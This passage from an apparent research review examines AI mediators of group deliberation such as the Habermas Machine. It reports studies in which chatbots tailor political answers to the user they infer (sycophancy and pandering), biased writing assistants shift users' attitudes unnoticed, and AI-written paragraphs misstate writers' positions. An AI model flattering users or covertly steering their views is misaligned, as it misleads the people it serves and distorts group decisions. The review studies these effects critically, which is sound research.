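Ordinary chatbots can also serve as mediators, so their political leanings matter for the first route. Researchers usually measure these leanings with questionnaires, and most find a lean to the left. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) found the same lean in six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On 500 survey questions that divide Americans by party, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers 70% to 77% of the time.

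They then added one sentence identifying the person asking as a conservative Republican. The share fell to between 14% and 43%, which put all six models closer to Republicans. Identifying the person as a progressive Democrat raised it only to between 85% and 93%. When the researchers asked the models who was probably asking the original, unlabelled questions, the usual answer was a researcher, pollster or academic. In 75% of cases, the models selected the Democratic answer as the one this person wanted. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that such audits partly measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whoever it seems to be talking to.

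A mediator reads what the members think, which gives it much stronger cues than a questionnaire provides. It is meant to adapt to the members' views, but it may do so incompletely, as GPT-5-mini did when it wrote statements on abortion for simulated conservatives.

Tests based on writing tasks give less uniform results. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports on 148,000 texts, including essays, policy briefs and social media posts, that six models wrote about 107 issues in Swedish politics. The models were usually near the middle of the Swedish parties. GPT's texts were mostly neutral, while Grok's differed markedly on migration, crime and gender. Hindi's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) describes a Washington Post analysis in which ChatGPT most often gave left-leaning arguments and Gemini gave arguments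 from both sides. Two tests from the same year got quite different results for ChatGPT, so a council can't settle the matter by looking up a model's score.

Models can also lean in ways that have little to do with left and right. ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) describes an experiment in which six chatbots backed a policy about 70% of the time when it already existed, but only about 34% when the same trade-off was presented as new. Hall, a researcher quoted by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, warns that even a neutral stance may reinforce existing arrangements. This is a serious concern for mediation because groups often meet to decide whether to change something. Such a lean would produce results like the 2022 statement that called current speed limits appropriate. But the Habermas Machine's assembly moved towards several policy changes, so a pull towards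 the status quo can't have been decisive there.

### Whether chatbots draw people towards the centre

Burn-Murdoch's Financial Times analysis, *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, used tens of thousands of survey responses to test how popular chatbots shape political conversations. All of the chatbots nudged people away from the most extreme positions. In the extract published by The Living Library, Grok guides conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek guide them towards the centre-left by similar amounts. Hardliners on both sides are nudged towards moderation even when the chatbot has information about their politics.

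The preprint *AI Pandering* seems to show the reverse, with chatbots shifting towards their users' views. Language models played users with different political views in conversations about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60% to 90% of conversations, and pandered most to users with extreme views.

Both findings can be true. Suppose a user stands at 9 on a ten-point scale and a chatbot's usual answers are at 4. If the chatbot shifts to 6 for this user, it has moved towards the user's view, but its answers are still three points more moderate than the user's. Its effect on the user's view then depends on whether people respond more to the remaining difference or to the apparent agreement. *AI Pandering* can't show which, because its users are simulated.

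When a group is divided, the mediator can't agree with everyone, so both tendencies would favour a text in the middle, which the members may welcome. A group that broadly agrees on something radical, such as abolishing prisons, has more reason to object if it receives a moderate statement about shorter sentences. That statement would look balanced to an outsider, even though the mediator would have moved the group away from what it wanted.

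### Text that people accept as their own

Members of a group can reject a slanted statement, but research on writing assistants suggests that they often won't notice the slant. In the experiments in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, some of the 2,582 participants wrote about subjects such as the death penalty with an autocomplete tool that the researchers had deliberately biased. In a survey afterwards, their views were closer to the AI's position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at about half a point on a five-point scale, and reports that most users found the suggestions reasonable and didn't recognise the bias.

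Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't prevent the shift. The suggestions also had more effect than ready-made arguments. The researchers attribute this to users in effect writing the biased view themselves. Members of a mediated group should be less exposed to this than users of autocomplete, because they write their opinions unaided and then read someone else's text. They would be more exposed if the software also helped them write their opinions or critiques.

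Warnings may work better when people can see that someone is trying to persuade them. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, an experiment with 2,144 Americans, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions. It was less persuasive when the researchers had first told people that it was biased against their party. A group statement is harder to guard against than an argument, because it is presented as what its readers already think.

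*How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people check text written in their name. In the main study, 1,501 people in the UK wrote paragraphs about political proposals. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph for each of them, based on their rating of the proposal, their notes or their own text. The researchers asked participants to edit the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, but participants edited it in only 23% of cases. They preferred the AI's paragraph to their own 63% of the time, and just over half of those who did said it reflected their opinion better.

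Readers who didn't know an AI was involved, however, judged the writers of the AI-assisted paragraphs to be 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on a scale of 0 to 100. They also judged them to be more like one another on 22 of 29 qualities. Most writers had said they didn't want AI to make their views seem more extreme. Here the AI made opinions seem more extreme rather than more moderate, so models don't have one fixed effect that a mediator would inherit. The results also weaken the argument that high endorsement protects a group from steering, because people can approve a text that misstates their position in a way they object to.

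Warnings about the distortion made no reliable difference in this study either, nor did an instruction telling the model to preserve the writer's position. A method similar to the Habermas Machine's did work. The software produced several drafts, and reward models picked the one predicted to come across as closest to the writer's own stance. This cut the exaggeration by 55%, but the share of people who preferred the AI's text fell from 59% to 49%. A mediator could select its drafts for accuracy in the same way, but its designers would have to accept lower approval ratings.

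### Who controls the leanings, and how outsiders could check them

The company that trains the model has the most control, because it chooses the training data and decides what counts as a good answer. Moa Johansson, one of the researchers behind the Swedish study, notes that Elon Musk has said he wants Grok to be closer to his own political views. Whoever runs the session then chooses the model, writes its instructions and sets the question. Members control only their opinions, critiques and votes. *Playing with the dials of belief* points out that outsiders can see little of how the major providers choose a model's settings or how often they change them. A council that used the same product in March and September might have worked with models that had different leanings.

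An outsider can still test a mediator by giving it mirrored groups. The auditor writes opinions for a group that splits three to two in favour of votes at 16, then a second set with equally good arguments that splits three to two against. If each statement gets a position score s from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour), then

slant = [ s(group) + s(mirrored group) ] / 2

A mediator that treats both sides alike might score 0.4 and −0.4, which average to a slant of zero. Scores of 0.5 and −0.2 average to a slant of 0.15 in favour. Unlike the test in the virtual assembly, this one can detect a slant that affects every group. But somebody has to judge whether the two sets of arguments are equally good.

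The auditor should also test the product that people use. The Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes how researchers at Princeton did this before the American midterm elections. They had 160 people put the same questions to ChatGPT through their own accounts, twice with its memory of past conversations on and twice with it off. Asking twice showed how much the answers varied even when the setting stayed the same. With memory on, the answers leaned towards the user's own party by a tenth of a standard deviation. Audits that query a model through its programming interface miss this effect. The effect is small and the analysis is preliminary, but an organiser who runs a mediator from a personal account would do well to switch the memory off.

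The other two routes require access to records. An auditor needs both the predicted rankings and the members' real ones to check whether a mediator predicts some kinds of people less accurately than others. To audit a facilitator, the auditor needs transcripts, preferably including some from sessions randomly assigned to run without the facilitator. The comparison should cover what the groups decided as well as how much they agreed, since only the decisions differed in the charity experiment.

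## Whether trust and understanding suffer when participants do not talk to each other

A mediator could pass all of these audits and still leave the members of the group strangers to each other. Critics claim that people who deliberate together come to trust one another, understand their opponents better, return each other's concessions and get better at handling disagreement. They think these benefits come from direct contact and that a good statement can't replace them, so a group loses them in caucus mediation, where each person communicates only with the mediator.

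Keeping participants from talking to each other might not harm trust or understanding. Arguing can leave people angrier with each other, and a page of text may be enough to teach someone an opponent's reasons. The Habermas Machine both replaces the human mediator with an AI and keeps participants from talking, so critics also have to separate the effects of these two changes.

### The argument for contact

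In Communications of the ACM, Sætra imagines people in isolated pods who develop policy by interacting only with the Habermas Machine. They would miss the disagreements and emotional reactions that, in Sætra's view, help people understand what others value. A written opinion may list three objections to votes at 16, but it won't show how strongly the writer holds each one. Sætra also criticises the 2024 experiments for not checking whether participants came to respect, trust or empathise with one another.

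Tessler, Evans and colleagues concede that trust, empathy and reciprocity are "largely absent" from digital deliberation, and that the anonymity of caucus mediation limits them further. They think how much this matters depends on the group's purpose, since a group trying to end a conflict may need trust above all, while a committee may mainly need a text. They leave open whether a good proposal requires trust, but warn that a policy with support in principle may fail in practice if the participants don't trust each other. They also weigh the loss against the interests of people who would be left out of a meeting, since a public decision can affect far more people than could ever meet, and a digital system could include many of them.

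Reciprocity is the clearest example of what is lost when participants do not talk to each other. Suppose someone who wants to keep the voting age at 18 writes in a private critique that they could accept votes at 16 in local elections. The mediator adds this to the revised statement. The other four members like the new text better, but they can't tell that anyone made a concession, so they have no reason to offer one in return. In a face-to-face discussion, they would have heard the offer and known who made it.

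### What privacy offers in return

Privacy may also have made that offer possible, since the person's allies weren't there to hear it. Tessler, Evans and colleagues argue that people in caucus mediation feel less pressure to say what sounds acceptable and may share their true feelings more openly. The AI won't judge them, and nobody else needs to know which view was theirs.

Speaking privately to a mediator plausibly makes people more candid, but the 2024 experiments didn't test this, because nobody in them had to state a view aloud to the group. Most participants were also strangers recruited online, who had little to fear from each other. In a village or a workplace, privacy could increase candour more. It could also reduce trust more, because people there have to go on dealing with each other but never hear what their neighbours or colleagues said frankly to the mediator.

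The only evidence from caucus mediation comes from surveys that the Habermas Machine's users filled in afterwards. Users reported learning about other viewpoints, which suggests that people can gain some understanding from a written statement. They also reported almost no unwanted pressure, which fits the argument for privacy. But someone can learn exactly why others oppose lowering the voting age to 16 and still think those people are selfish. To detect a change in trust, the researchers would have had to ask participants what they thought of one another before and after the session.

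### What happens when opponents meet

In 1954, the psychologist Gordon Allport proposed the contact hypothesis, which is that members of hostile groups come to dislike each other less if they meet as equals, share a goal, cooperate and have an institution's support. People who use an AI mediator can have equal standing and a shared task, but they work on it without ever meeting each other.

In September 2019, America in One Room brought 523 registered voters from across the United States to a Dallas hotel for a long weekend to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy face to face. They stayed in the same groups of about 13 throughout, while a control group of 844 people only answered the surveys. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* reports large decreases in affective polarisation, which is dislike of the people on the other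 side rather than disagreement with their policies. Republicans and Democrats also moved closer together on 20 of the 26 proposals that had divided them most.

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, followed both groups for over a year. After ten months, the participants' policy views had moved most of the way back, and the remaining change was hard to distinguish from the control group's. Other effects lasted. Participants followed the 2020 election campaign more closely than the control group and were more likely to think their political opinions were worth listening to. They were also more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress. They hadn't shown this gain in knowledge right after the weekend, so they must have learned it later.

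Fishkin and colleagues call this a "civic awakening", and think it helps explain a difference in voting plans. A year after the weekend, participants favoured Joe Biden over Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 in the control group. They define a civic awakening as changing one's policy views during the weekend, following the campaign, feeling that one's opinions count and knowing more about politics. The definition doesn't include trust in opponents. The follow-up therefore supports the claim that deliberation makes people more engaged citizens, but it doesn't show that participants stayed less hostile to the other party.

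As in other deliberative polls, the participants in Dallas also read briefing materials and questioned experts, and they spent four days away from their usual news and company. The control group did none of this, so the drop in hostility can't be attributed to conversation alone. Backström, Grönlund and colleagues, in *The Influence of Deliberative Mini-Public Participation on the Development of Civic Virtues*, describe the evidence that deliberation makes better citizens as "somewhat mixed" and less robust than the evidence that it changes opinions.

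### Talking by video, with software as the moderator

If participants need to talk to each other, they may not need to be in the same room or have a human moderator. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a Stanford platform on which small groups, ideally of 8 to 15 people, talk by video while software moderates. The software runs a queue of speakers, limits how long each can talk, privately nudges quiet members to join in and displays arguments that the organisers have vetted. Most of this is timekeeping, although the nudges use language processing to suggest arguments that the group has barely discussed. More than 30,000 people used the platform between 2018 and 2025.

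A 2023 evaluation found that the platform's users were about as satisfied as participants in a comparable in-person deliberation. Tessler, Evans and colleagues report that both groups also gave similar ratings to statements such as "I learned a lot about people very different from me". That item is closer to the critics' concern than anything in the Habermas Machine's surveys, because it is about people as well as their views. But the evaluation compared separate events, so differences between the participants could have hidden a real effect.

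A Finnish experiment, the Citizens' Parliament, avoided this problem. It randomly assigned 671 people to talk face to face with a human moderator, by video with a human moderator, or on the Stanford platform without one. All discussed drug policy and fuel prices over a weekend and could question experts. Backström and colleagues report that opinions changed, people learned and the groups depolarised to a similar extent in all three settings. Kimmo Grönlund, one of the organisers, says in Lovio's *671 Finns took part in the Citizens' Parliament* that the setting made little difference to how participants experienced the discussions. A randomised trial in Nepal, where people on the platform could hear but not see each other, gave mostly the same result.

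The Finnish researchers also collected data relevant to critics' concerns about trust and understanding. *Good deliberation regardless of mode?*, by Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues, lists affective polarisation among the survey topics, although its hypotheses concern opinions and knowledge. Backström and colleagues set out to compare perspective-taking, political trust, political efficacy and attitudes to democracy across the three settings, but their conference abstract gives no results for these. Political trust usually means trust in parliaments and parties, so even results on it may not show whether participants trusted each other.

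Nesta's *We tested deliberation's biggest assumption. It didn't hold up* describes a similar test in Britain. In 2025 Nesta, an innovation foundation, randomly assigned 280 people to workshops about AI in public services, half online and half in person, with the same facilitators and materials. People enjoyed the in-person workshops slightly more (9.26 out of 10, compared with 8.75 online). But Nesta found no significant difference in how much attitudes changed or in the quality of deliberation, including whether people listened to one another.

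Nesta argues that an experiment able to detect a half-point difference in enjoyment probably didn't miss any larger effects. This is less convincing for the quality scores, which averaged 4.76 out of 5 and so had little room to differ. Nesta offers to run such workshops on the platform it tested, so it has an interest in the result. The only trust it measured was trust in public sector AI, and it still lists building trusting relationships with participants as a good reason to meet face to face.

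The Stanford developers, Gelauff and colleagues, also see a loss, saying that people bond over coffee and shared meals in ways "we have not been able to replicate" online. Moving a discussion to video seems to preserve most of what researchers have measured, but it removes the informal parts of the day, when people may learn that an opponent also has a teenage daughter or a long commute. Caucus mediation removes both this informal contact and the discussion itself.

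### When an AI suggests what to say

AI can also help people write their messages to each other. Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025) studied this in *AI-Mediated Communication Reshapes Social Structure in Opinion-Diverse Groups*, with 557 people in 60 online sessions. Participants discussed a controversial topic in groups of two to four. After each three-minute round, they could stay, join another group or start a new one, so the researchers could see whether people chose to be with those who agreed with them.

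In a third of the sessions, people wrote all their own messages. In another third, GPT-4o suggested messages to help each person express their own stance. In the rest, its suggestions also took the other members' stances into account, to foster mutual understanding. The researchers measured clustering on a scale from −1 to 1, where higher values mean that people more often share a group with those who think like them.

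| Measure | Stance-based help | Group-aware help |
|---|---|---|
| Share of messages that came from GPT-4o | 45.1% | 37.0% |
| Number of self-written messages, compared with no help | 24.2% fewer | 24.5% fewer |
| Clustering by opinion over four rounds | No clear difference from no help | Fell by 0.135 |
| Distance between different groups' average opinions | Grew more than with no help | No clear difference from no help |

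People with group-aware help ended up among people with more mixed views. The likely reason is that messages were friendlier, including those that people wrote themselves. Participants rarely changed their stance in any condition, so the mixing didn't come from agreement. Willingness to keep talking to opponents is arguably better evidence of goodwill than a survey answer. The effect of stance-based help is less certain. According to the paper's summary, it increased clustering, but it made no significant difference on the main measure, and only the distance between groups grew.

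The experiment shows that people can talk through an AI without being driven apart, and that changing the AI's instructions can change whom they choose to talk to. But people sent 96.3% of the suggestions they used without editing them, so some of the warmth that kept groups mixed came from GPT-4o. Huq and colleagues didn't test whether the goodwill would last in a conversation without the AI.

### When people talk to an AI before they meet

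Before their group discussions, the 1,173 people in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* used a chatbot, did a written exercise or watched an unrelated video. The chatbot asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. The chatbot groups' discussions scored an average of 0.31 standard deviations higher in quality than the video groups' (d = 0.31), which means that about 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. The benefit was larger (d = 0.38) in groups whose members disagreed at the start, and absent in groups without opposing views.

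The effects on empathy were weaker. Before the discussion, people who had used the chatbot reported slightly more empathy for opponents than those who had done the written exercise (d = 0.15), but not significantly more than those who had watched the video. They also reported understanding opponents' reasons slightly better than both other groups did. So a chatbot may help people understand why others disagree, but this experiment is poor evidence that it increases empathy for them.

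After the discussion, the three groups gave similar answers on most questions. The researchers suggest that the chatbot had let people rehearse the debate, and that the others caught up once they had a real one. If they are right, this partly supports the critics, because human conversation would provide the same understanding as the chatbot. It would also mean that a chatbot could provide some of that understanding to people who will never meet, such as the users of a caucus mediator.

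But talking to an AI doesn't reliably increase empathy. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) reports an experiment in which people argued either for their own view or for the opposite one, with or without an AI partner. Among those who defended their own view, people with an AI partner showed more cognitive empathy, a grasp of how others think, than people without one (d = 0.74), but among those who defended the opposite view, they showed less (d = 0.53). Perhaps having to win an argument left the second group less time to think about why anyone would hold the view they were defending. A designer who adds a chatbot to help people understand each other would therefore have to test it in the particular exercise they plan to use.

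### Whether people still learn to handle disagreement

A separate problem is that people may get less practice at finding compromises, a skill they could use in later disputes. Fishkin and colleagues trace the idea that people learn such skills through public service back to John Stuart Mill, who called juries and parish offices "schools of public spirit". People in these roles have to weigh interests other than their own and find terms that others can accept. A mediator that drafts the compromise does the hardest part of this work for them. Users of the Habermas Machine still have to explain their opinions and criticise a draft, but they don't have to work out what would satisfy an opponent.

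Agora, the drafting exercise by Ravi and colleagues, uses AI to teach people to do this themselves. An AI interviewed 90 people by voice about the minimum wage and about whether companies should favour domestic job applicants. Students then wrote policies on both subjects, and a model predicted how much each interviewee would support them. In the full version, students could click on an interviewee to hear about a minute of that person's recorded voice, describing experiences and reasons relevant to the proposal. They could then revise the policy and see how the predicted support changed.

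In a trial with 44 students, the control group saw how support was distributed but not the reasons for it. Students with the full version rated their understanding of others higher (5.60 compared with 4.72, d = 0.82). Their policies also acknowledged opposing views more often (0.59 compared with 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1). The groups did not differ significantly on the other four self-rated scales, including problem-solving.

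In interviews, several students with the full version said they first chased a high score, then looked for terms both camps could accept. After hearing that skilled workers wanted their pay to stay ahead, one combined a higher general minimum wage with a still higher one for first responders. A student in the control group described "adding more and more words that kind of mask the meaning" to win support. Since the control group's policies won about as much predicted support, people who seek approval without hearing anyone's reasons may learn to be vague, the same fault critics expect of AI mediators.

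The trial doesn't show that students acquired a lasting skill, because they rated their own understanding after a single session of 30 to 45 minutes and nobody tested them later on a new dispute without the tool. A recorded interviewee also can't interrupt, take offence or make a counter-offer. Still, the students seemed to get something from a human voice that they hadn't got from numbers. An AI mediator could therefore let members hear short recordings of one another along with the draft statement, though they would give up some privacy.

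### Is the AI to blame, or the missing conversation?

The evidence can be sorted by whether participants talk to each other and by whether a person or software runs the process.

| | Members talk to each other | Members never talk |
|---|---|---|
| A person runs it | Hostility fell sharply after America in One Room | Human mediators in the 2024 contest, with no published test of trust |
| Software runs it | In Finland, opinions and experiences were much the same as with human moderators | The Habermas Machine, with surveys only after the session |

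Replacing the moderator with software did no obvious harm as long as people could still talk. A human mediator who kept the members apart would also prevent them from hearing each other's offers or forming friendships. So if users of the Habermas Machine do miss out on trust and reciprocity, the lack of conversation is a more likely cause than the AI. The AI itself might still reduce trust in the result. Tessler, Evans and colleagues warn of algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject what an algorithm produces even when the algorithm does better than a person. A group might reject a compromise from a machine even if it would accept the same text from a respected neighbour.

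The right-hand column of the grid contains no measurement of trust between members, so the size of the loss is unknown. A Finnish experiment with about 400 university students may fill part of the gap. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?* (Jäske, Kulha and colleagues) describes four versions of a deliberation about AI in higher education, held in spring 2026, which differ in whether AI helps students learn about the topic and whether it helps integrate their viewpoints. The researchers measured trust, but the abstract reports no results. The experiment can show whether AI affects trust, but not what happens when people stop talking, because it varies only the use of AI.

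To separate the effect of not talking from the effect of using an AI, researchers could randomly assign groups of five to one of four conditions. Members would either talk by video or communicate only with the mediator, and either a trained person or an AI would write the group statement. Everyone would get the same briefing, the same amount of time and a chance to criticise the draft. If contact matters, groups that talked should show more trust whoever wrote the statement, and if the AI matters, groups with a human writer should show more trust whether or not they talked.

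Surveys before and after the session could record how warmly members feel towards their opponents, but measuring behaviour would be more convincing. In a trust game, each person receives £5 and can send any part of it to an opponent. The researchers triple the amount sent, and the opponent decides how much to give back. The amount sent reflects trust, and the amount returned reflects reciprocity. Members could also write down the other side's best argument and let the other side grade it, which would measure understanding. They could then try to settle a new dispute without a mediator, which would measure their skill at resolving disagreements. Repeating these tests six months later would show which changes last.

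The experiment would have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, the total number of people is roughly

N = 2 × (15.7 / d²) × 1.4

where the factor 1.4 allows for members of the same group giving similar answers (it assumes a correlation of 0.1). If talking raises trust by d = 0.3, about 500 people are enough. If the effect is only 0.15, like the difference in empathy between the chatbot and the written exercise, the researchers need about 2,000. They would need four times as many to detect an equally large difference between the effect of talking in groups with an AI and its effect in groups with a human mediator.

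A fifth condition would be the most useful for anyone planning a real session. Members would first write to the mediator in private and then meet to discuss its draft. They could write frankly and still learn in the meeting who had compromised, if those people were willing to say so.

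## How much time and money AI mediation saves, and what limits the saving

Much of the appeal of AI mediation is that it saves time. Tessler and colleagues report that the Habermas Machine drafted statements within seconds, while human mediators needed several minutes. With rounds of about 15 minutes, a group could finish three questions in about an hour. A meeting to discuss the AI mediator's draft would use up some of the time saved.

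### What an assembly costs, and which part the machine replaces

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, has collected 289 deliberative processes that public authorities commissioned between 1986 and 2019. Česnulaitytė's *Models of representative deliberative processes* gives their average size and length, and *Key trends*, also by Česnulaitytė, gives average costs. The last row shows the virtual assembly that Tessler and colleagues ran in 2023.

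| Format | People | Meeting time | First to last meeting | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8 days | 47 weeks | €1.82 million |
| Citizens' jury | 34 | 4.1 days | 5 weeks | €67,000 |
| Deliberative poll | 226 | 1.6 days | Under a week | No data |
| Virtual assembly with the Habermas Machine | 200 | 3 hours | 2 weeks | Not published |

At seven hours a day, a member of an average citizens' assembly spends about 130 hours in meetings, more than forty times as long as a member of the virtual one. The cost figure for assemblies comes from only six that the OECD counted, in Canada and Ireland. More recent Irish figures are similar. Mc Donagh, in *Citizens' assemblies cost taxpayers over €6.8 million, new figures reveal*, lists five assemblies since 2016, the first of which covered five topics and cost more than €2 million. Smaller assemblies can be much cheaper.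 DemocracyNext's *Before the assembly*, a guide for organisers, gives costs from €23,000 for a local assembly in Brazil to several million euros for a national one in France.

Most of the difference in time has little to do with AI. The virtual assembly met online, which any assembly could do, and left out the usual fact-finding and expert testimony. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė report that 79% of the OECD's cases included sessions with experts.

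The machine's role was to write the statements. Suppose the 200 members sat in 40 groups of five, and each group needed a first and a revised statement on nine questions, or 720 texts in all. If a human mediator would have taken five minutes over each, the machine saved 60 hours of skilled work. It also removed the need to find 40 mediators who were free at the same time. For a small council, this could decide whether a consultation happens at all. But 60 hours is small compared with the roughly 12,000 hours that the members of an average citizens' assembly together spend in meetings.

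An AI mediator does not shorten the preparation either. About half of the OECD's cases with known preparation times needed at least 12 weeks before the first meeting. DemocracyNext allows two months for the lottery that selects the members, and organisers in Canada and Australia typically post 10,000 to 20,000 invitations to fill one panel. Tessler and colleagues also needed a specialist non-profit, the Sortition Foundation, to recruit their representative sample.

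Tessler, Evans and colleagues suggest that AI could also speed up the learning phase, as an "expert on tap" that answers questions from a vetted set of sources. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, favour using AI to expand deliberation but doubt that it can make this phase much faster. They think AI should make information easier to get, but that people still need time to understand other views and reconsider their own.

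Tessler, Evans and colleagues give an example of slow consultation that supports this. Doctors, patients and advocates in the United States spent 20 years revising the rules for allocating donated kidneys, and ended with a ten-variable formula that both doctors and patients praised. Faster drafting might have saved them some meetings, but drafting seems unlikely to have taken up much of the 20 years, because they had to decide how to weigh a patient's age against medical urgency.

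### Fishkin's trilemma

Supporters also hope that AI will make possible a kind of deliberation that money alone can't buy. In Fishkin's trilemma, participation, equality and deliberation conflict because speaking time adds up. If everyone in a discussion speaks for two minutes, ten people need 20 minutes and 1,000 people need more than 33 hours. To save time, the organiser can invite fewer people, which sacrifices participation; let a few people do most of the talking, which sacrifices equality; or skip the discussion and hold a vote, which sacrifices deliberation. Online forums often sacrifice equality, because anyone may join but organised interests can dominate.

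With an AI mediator, everyone writes at the same time, so adding people doesn't lengthen a five-minute writing stage. Reading a thousand 65-word opinions would take each member about four and a half hours, while reading a group statement takes half a minute. Tessler and colleagues noted in 2024 that Gemini 1.5 could already process a thousand opinions at once. Enríquez and colleagues write that each extra participant requires computing time instead of staff time, and that computing of a given quality has become roughly ten times cheaper every year.

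This makes mass participation affordable, and it can preserve equality if the reward model predicts everyone's preferences about equally well. AI shifts the trade-off between mass participation and deep deliberation but doesn't remove it, because writing a paragraph and criticising a draft takes more thought than voting in a referendum but much less than taking part in an assembly.

### A thousand people and 111 statements

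The hierarchy that Tessler, Evans and colleagues propose for 1,000 residents, with 100 tables of ten grouped into ten clusters, would produce 100 + 10 + 1 = 111 statements. With opinions and statements of the same average length as in the 2024 experiments, the stages would look like this:

| Stage | Statements | Each one draws on | What it could lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | 100 | 10 opinions, 650 words | A point that only one resident made |
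| Clusters | 10 | 10 table statements, 1,260 words | Figures and conditions that differ from table to table |
| Final text | 1 | 10 cluster statements, 1,260 words | Exceptions that matter to one cluster, and the reasons behind them |

The hierarchy doesn't make room for more detail in the final text, because a mediator that merged all the opinions directly would also have to reduce 65,000 words to about 126. A resident could use the other 110 statements to find the stage at which a point disappeared. But if each of the three stages kept four-fifths of the residents' points, only about half would reach the final text (0.8³ = 0.51).

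The 2024 experiments combined at most five opinions at a time, so even a table of ten would be untested. The reward model was trained to predict what one person with one opinion would like, but at the later stages it would have to predict what a whole table would like. The proposal also does not specify who would rank the drafts at those stages.

One possibility is to give each table one vote. Suppose each table's statement follows the majority of its members, and each cluster's statement follows the majority of its tables. A proposal could then win with six supporters at each of six tables in each of six clusters, which is 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 people, even if the other 784 were all against it. Random seating makes this extremely unlikely, but it becomes more likely if people are seated by neighbourhood, because neighbours tend to hold similar views.

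But random seating has a drawback for minorities. If 100 of the 1,000 residents share an unusual view, the typical table has one of them or none. The chance that they form a majority at even one of the 100 tables is about 1.5%. Their view reaches the next stage only if the mediator records dissent at the tables. If they all sat together, they would fill a cluster and supply one of the ten texts that the final statement is based on.

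Alternatively, all 1,000 residents could rank and criticise the drafts at every stage. This treats everyone equally, but everyone has to stay for three rounds, and at the last stage the mediator has to handle 1,000 critiques of one text, which the hierarchy was supposed to avoid.

### Checking the text and the people behind it

If an organiser presents a text as the view of 1,000 people, somebody has to check that it is. Tessler, Evans and colleagues ask how anyone would know whether the model had made up the opinions behind a statement. With the hierarchy, checking one table's statement means reading fewer than 800 words. One person could read all 111 statements and everything they draw on in about six and a half hours, although judging whether each statement is faithful would take longer.

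Reading a random sample is quicker but catches only some errors. If the text says that most residents want votes at 16, reading 100 of the 1,000 opinions would estimate the true share to within about ten percentage points. But if five residents raised an objection that the text omits, the sample has only a 41% chance of including any of them.

Tessler, Evans and colleagues also suggest having a second AI criticise the mediator's text, and cite a 2022 experiment in which people found more flaws in summaries when an AI helped them look. This could considerably reduce the work of checking, but a second AI with similar training may miss the same things as the mediator.

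Organisers must also check that the participants are real. Members of any group can exaggerate their views, but AI lets one person submit hundreds of different, plausible opinions. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that AI can "manufacture the appearance of citizen voice", and argues that governments using AI for public deliberation must also protect deliberation from AI. It describes a California bill, SB 1159, as an attempt to do this.

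Some platforms verify people's identities and then let them take part under a pseudonym. A lottery gives stronger protection against manipulation because people can't volunteer, so nobody can sign up 200 times. The lottery is one of the slowest parts of organising an assembly, but an organiser who drops it to save two months makes the result much easier to manipulate.

### People who would rather not join

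The Habermas Machine's users mostly liked it, but they had already agreed to take part. In *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) surveyed people who hadn't. In February 2025 they showed 1,850 Germans descriptions of tasks involved in running a deliberation, such as summarising contributions or checking facts. Each person saw six of twelve tasks, chosen at random, three that a human would perform and three that an AI would. After each one, they said how interested they would be in joining the deliberation and rated the quality they expected.

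Average willingness to join was 3.95 overall, and it was 0.30 points lower when an AI did the task. Expected quality was 0.29 points lower. These effects are small, about 0.15 and 0.22 standard deviations. The drop in willingness was about as large as the difference between people two points apart in political interest, since each point of political interest went with a 0.13-point difference in willingness.

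In an exploratory comparison of tasks, people were especially put off by AI that summarised content, structured arguments or combined opinions, which is most of what a mediator does. They didn't mind AI fact-checkers, although Jungherr and Rauchfleisch consider AI less suited to fact-checking.

The reluctance was also stronger among people who worried more about AI. Having AI run the session lowered interest by 0.30 points for someone with average attitudes, and by a further 0.13 for each additional point of concern about AI's risks. The drop would therefore be only 0.04 points for someone two points less worried than average, but 0.56 for someone two points more worried. An AI-run assembly could match the population on age, sex and education and still contain too few people who distrust AI, which would be a particular problem if the question was about AI.

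The experiment measured interest in a hypothetical event, not attendance, and attitudes may have changed since. People may also become more favourable after trying a mediator, but they decide whether to accept an invitation before then, so their attitudes beforehand are the ones that matter for recruitment. Organisers could respond by selecting members partly for their attitude to AI. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė note that matching the population on demographics isn't always enough for a credible panel, and some topics also require a balance of attitudes.

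### Habermolt, where the AI takes part for you

When an AI mediates, people still have to write, read and rank. *HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) tested a public platform where AI agents can do this work for them. An agent interviews each user and stores what it learns in a memory. It can then join deliberations by itself, write an opinion on the user's behalf, propose group statements and rank those of other agents. The Schulze method picks the winning statement, as in the Habermas Machine. By May 2026 the platform had hosted 140 deliberations, with 2,404 opinions from 159 agents.

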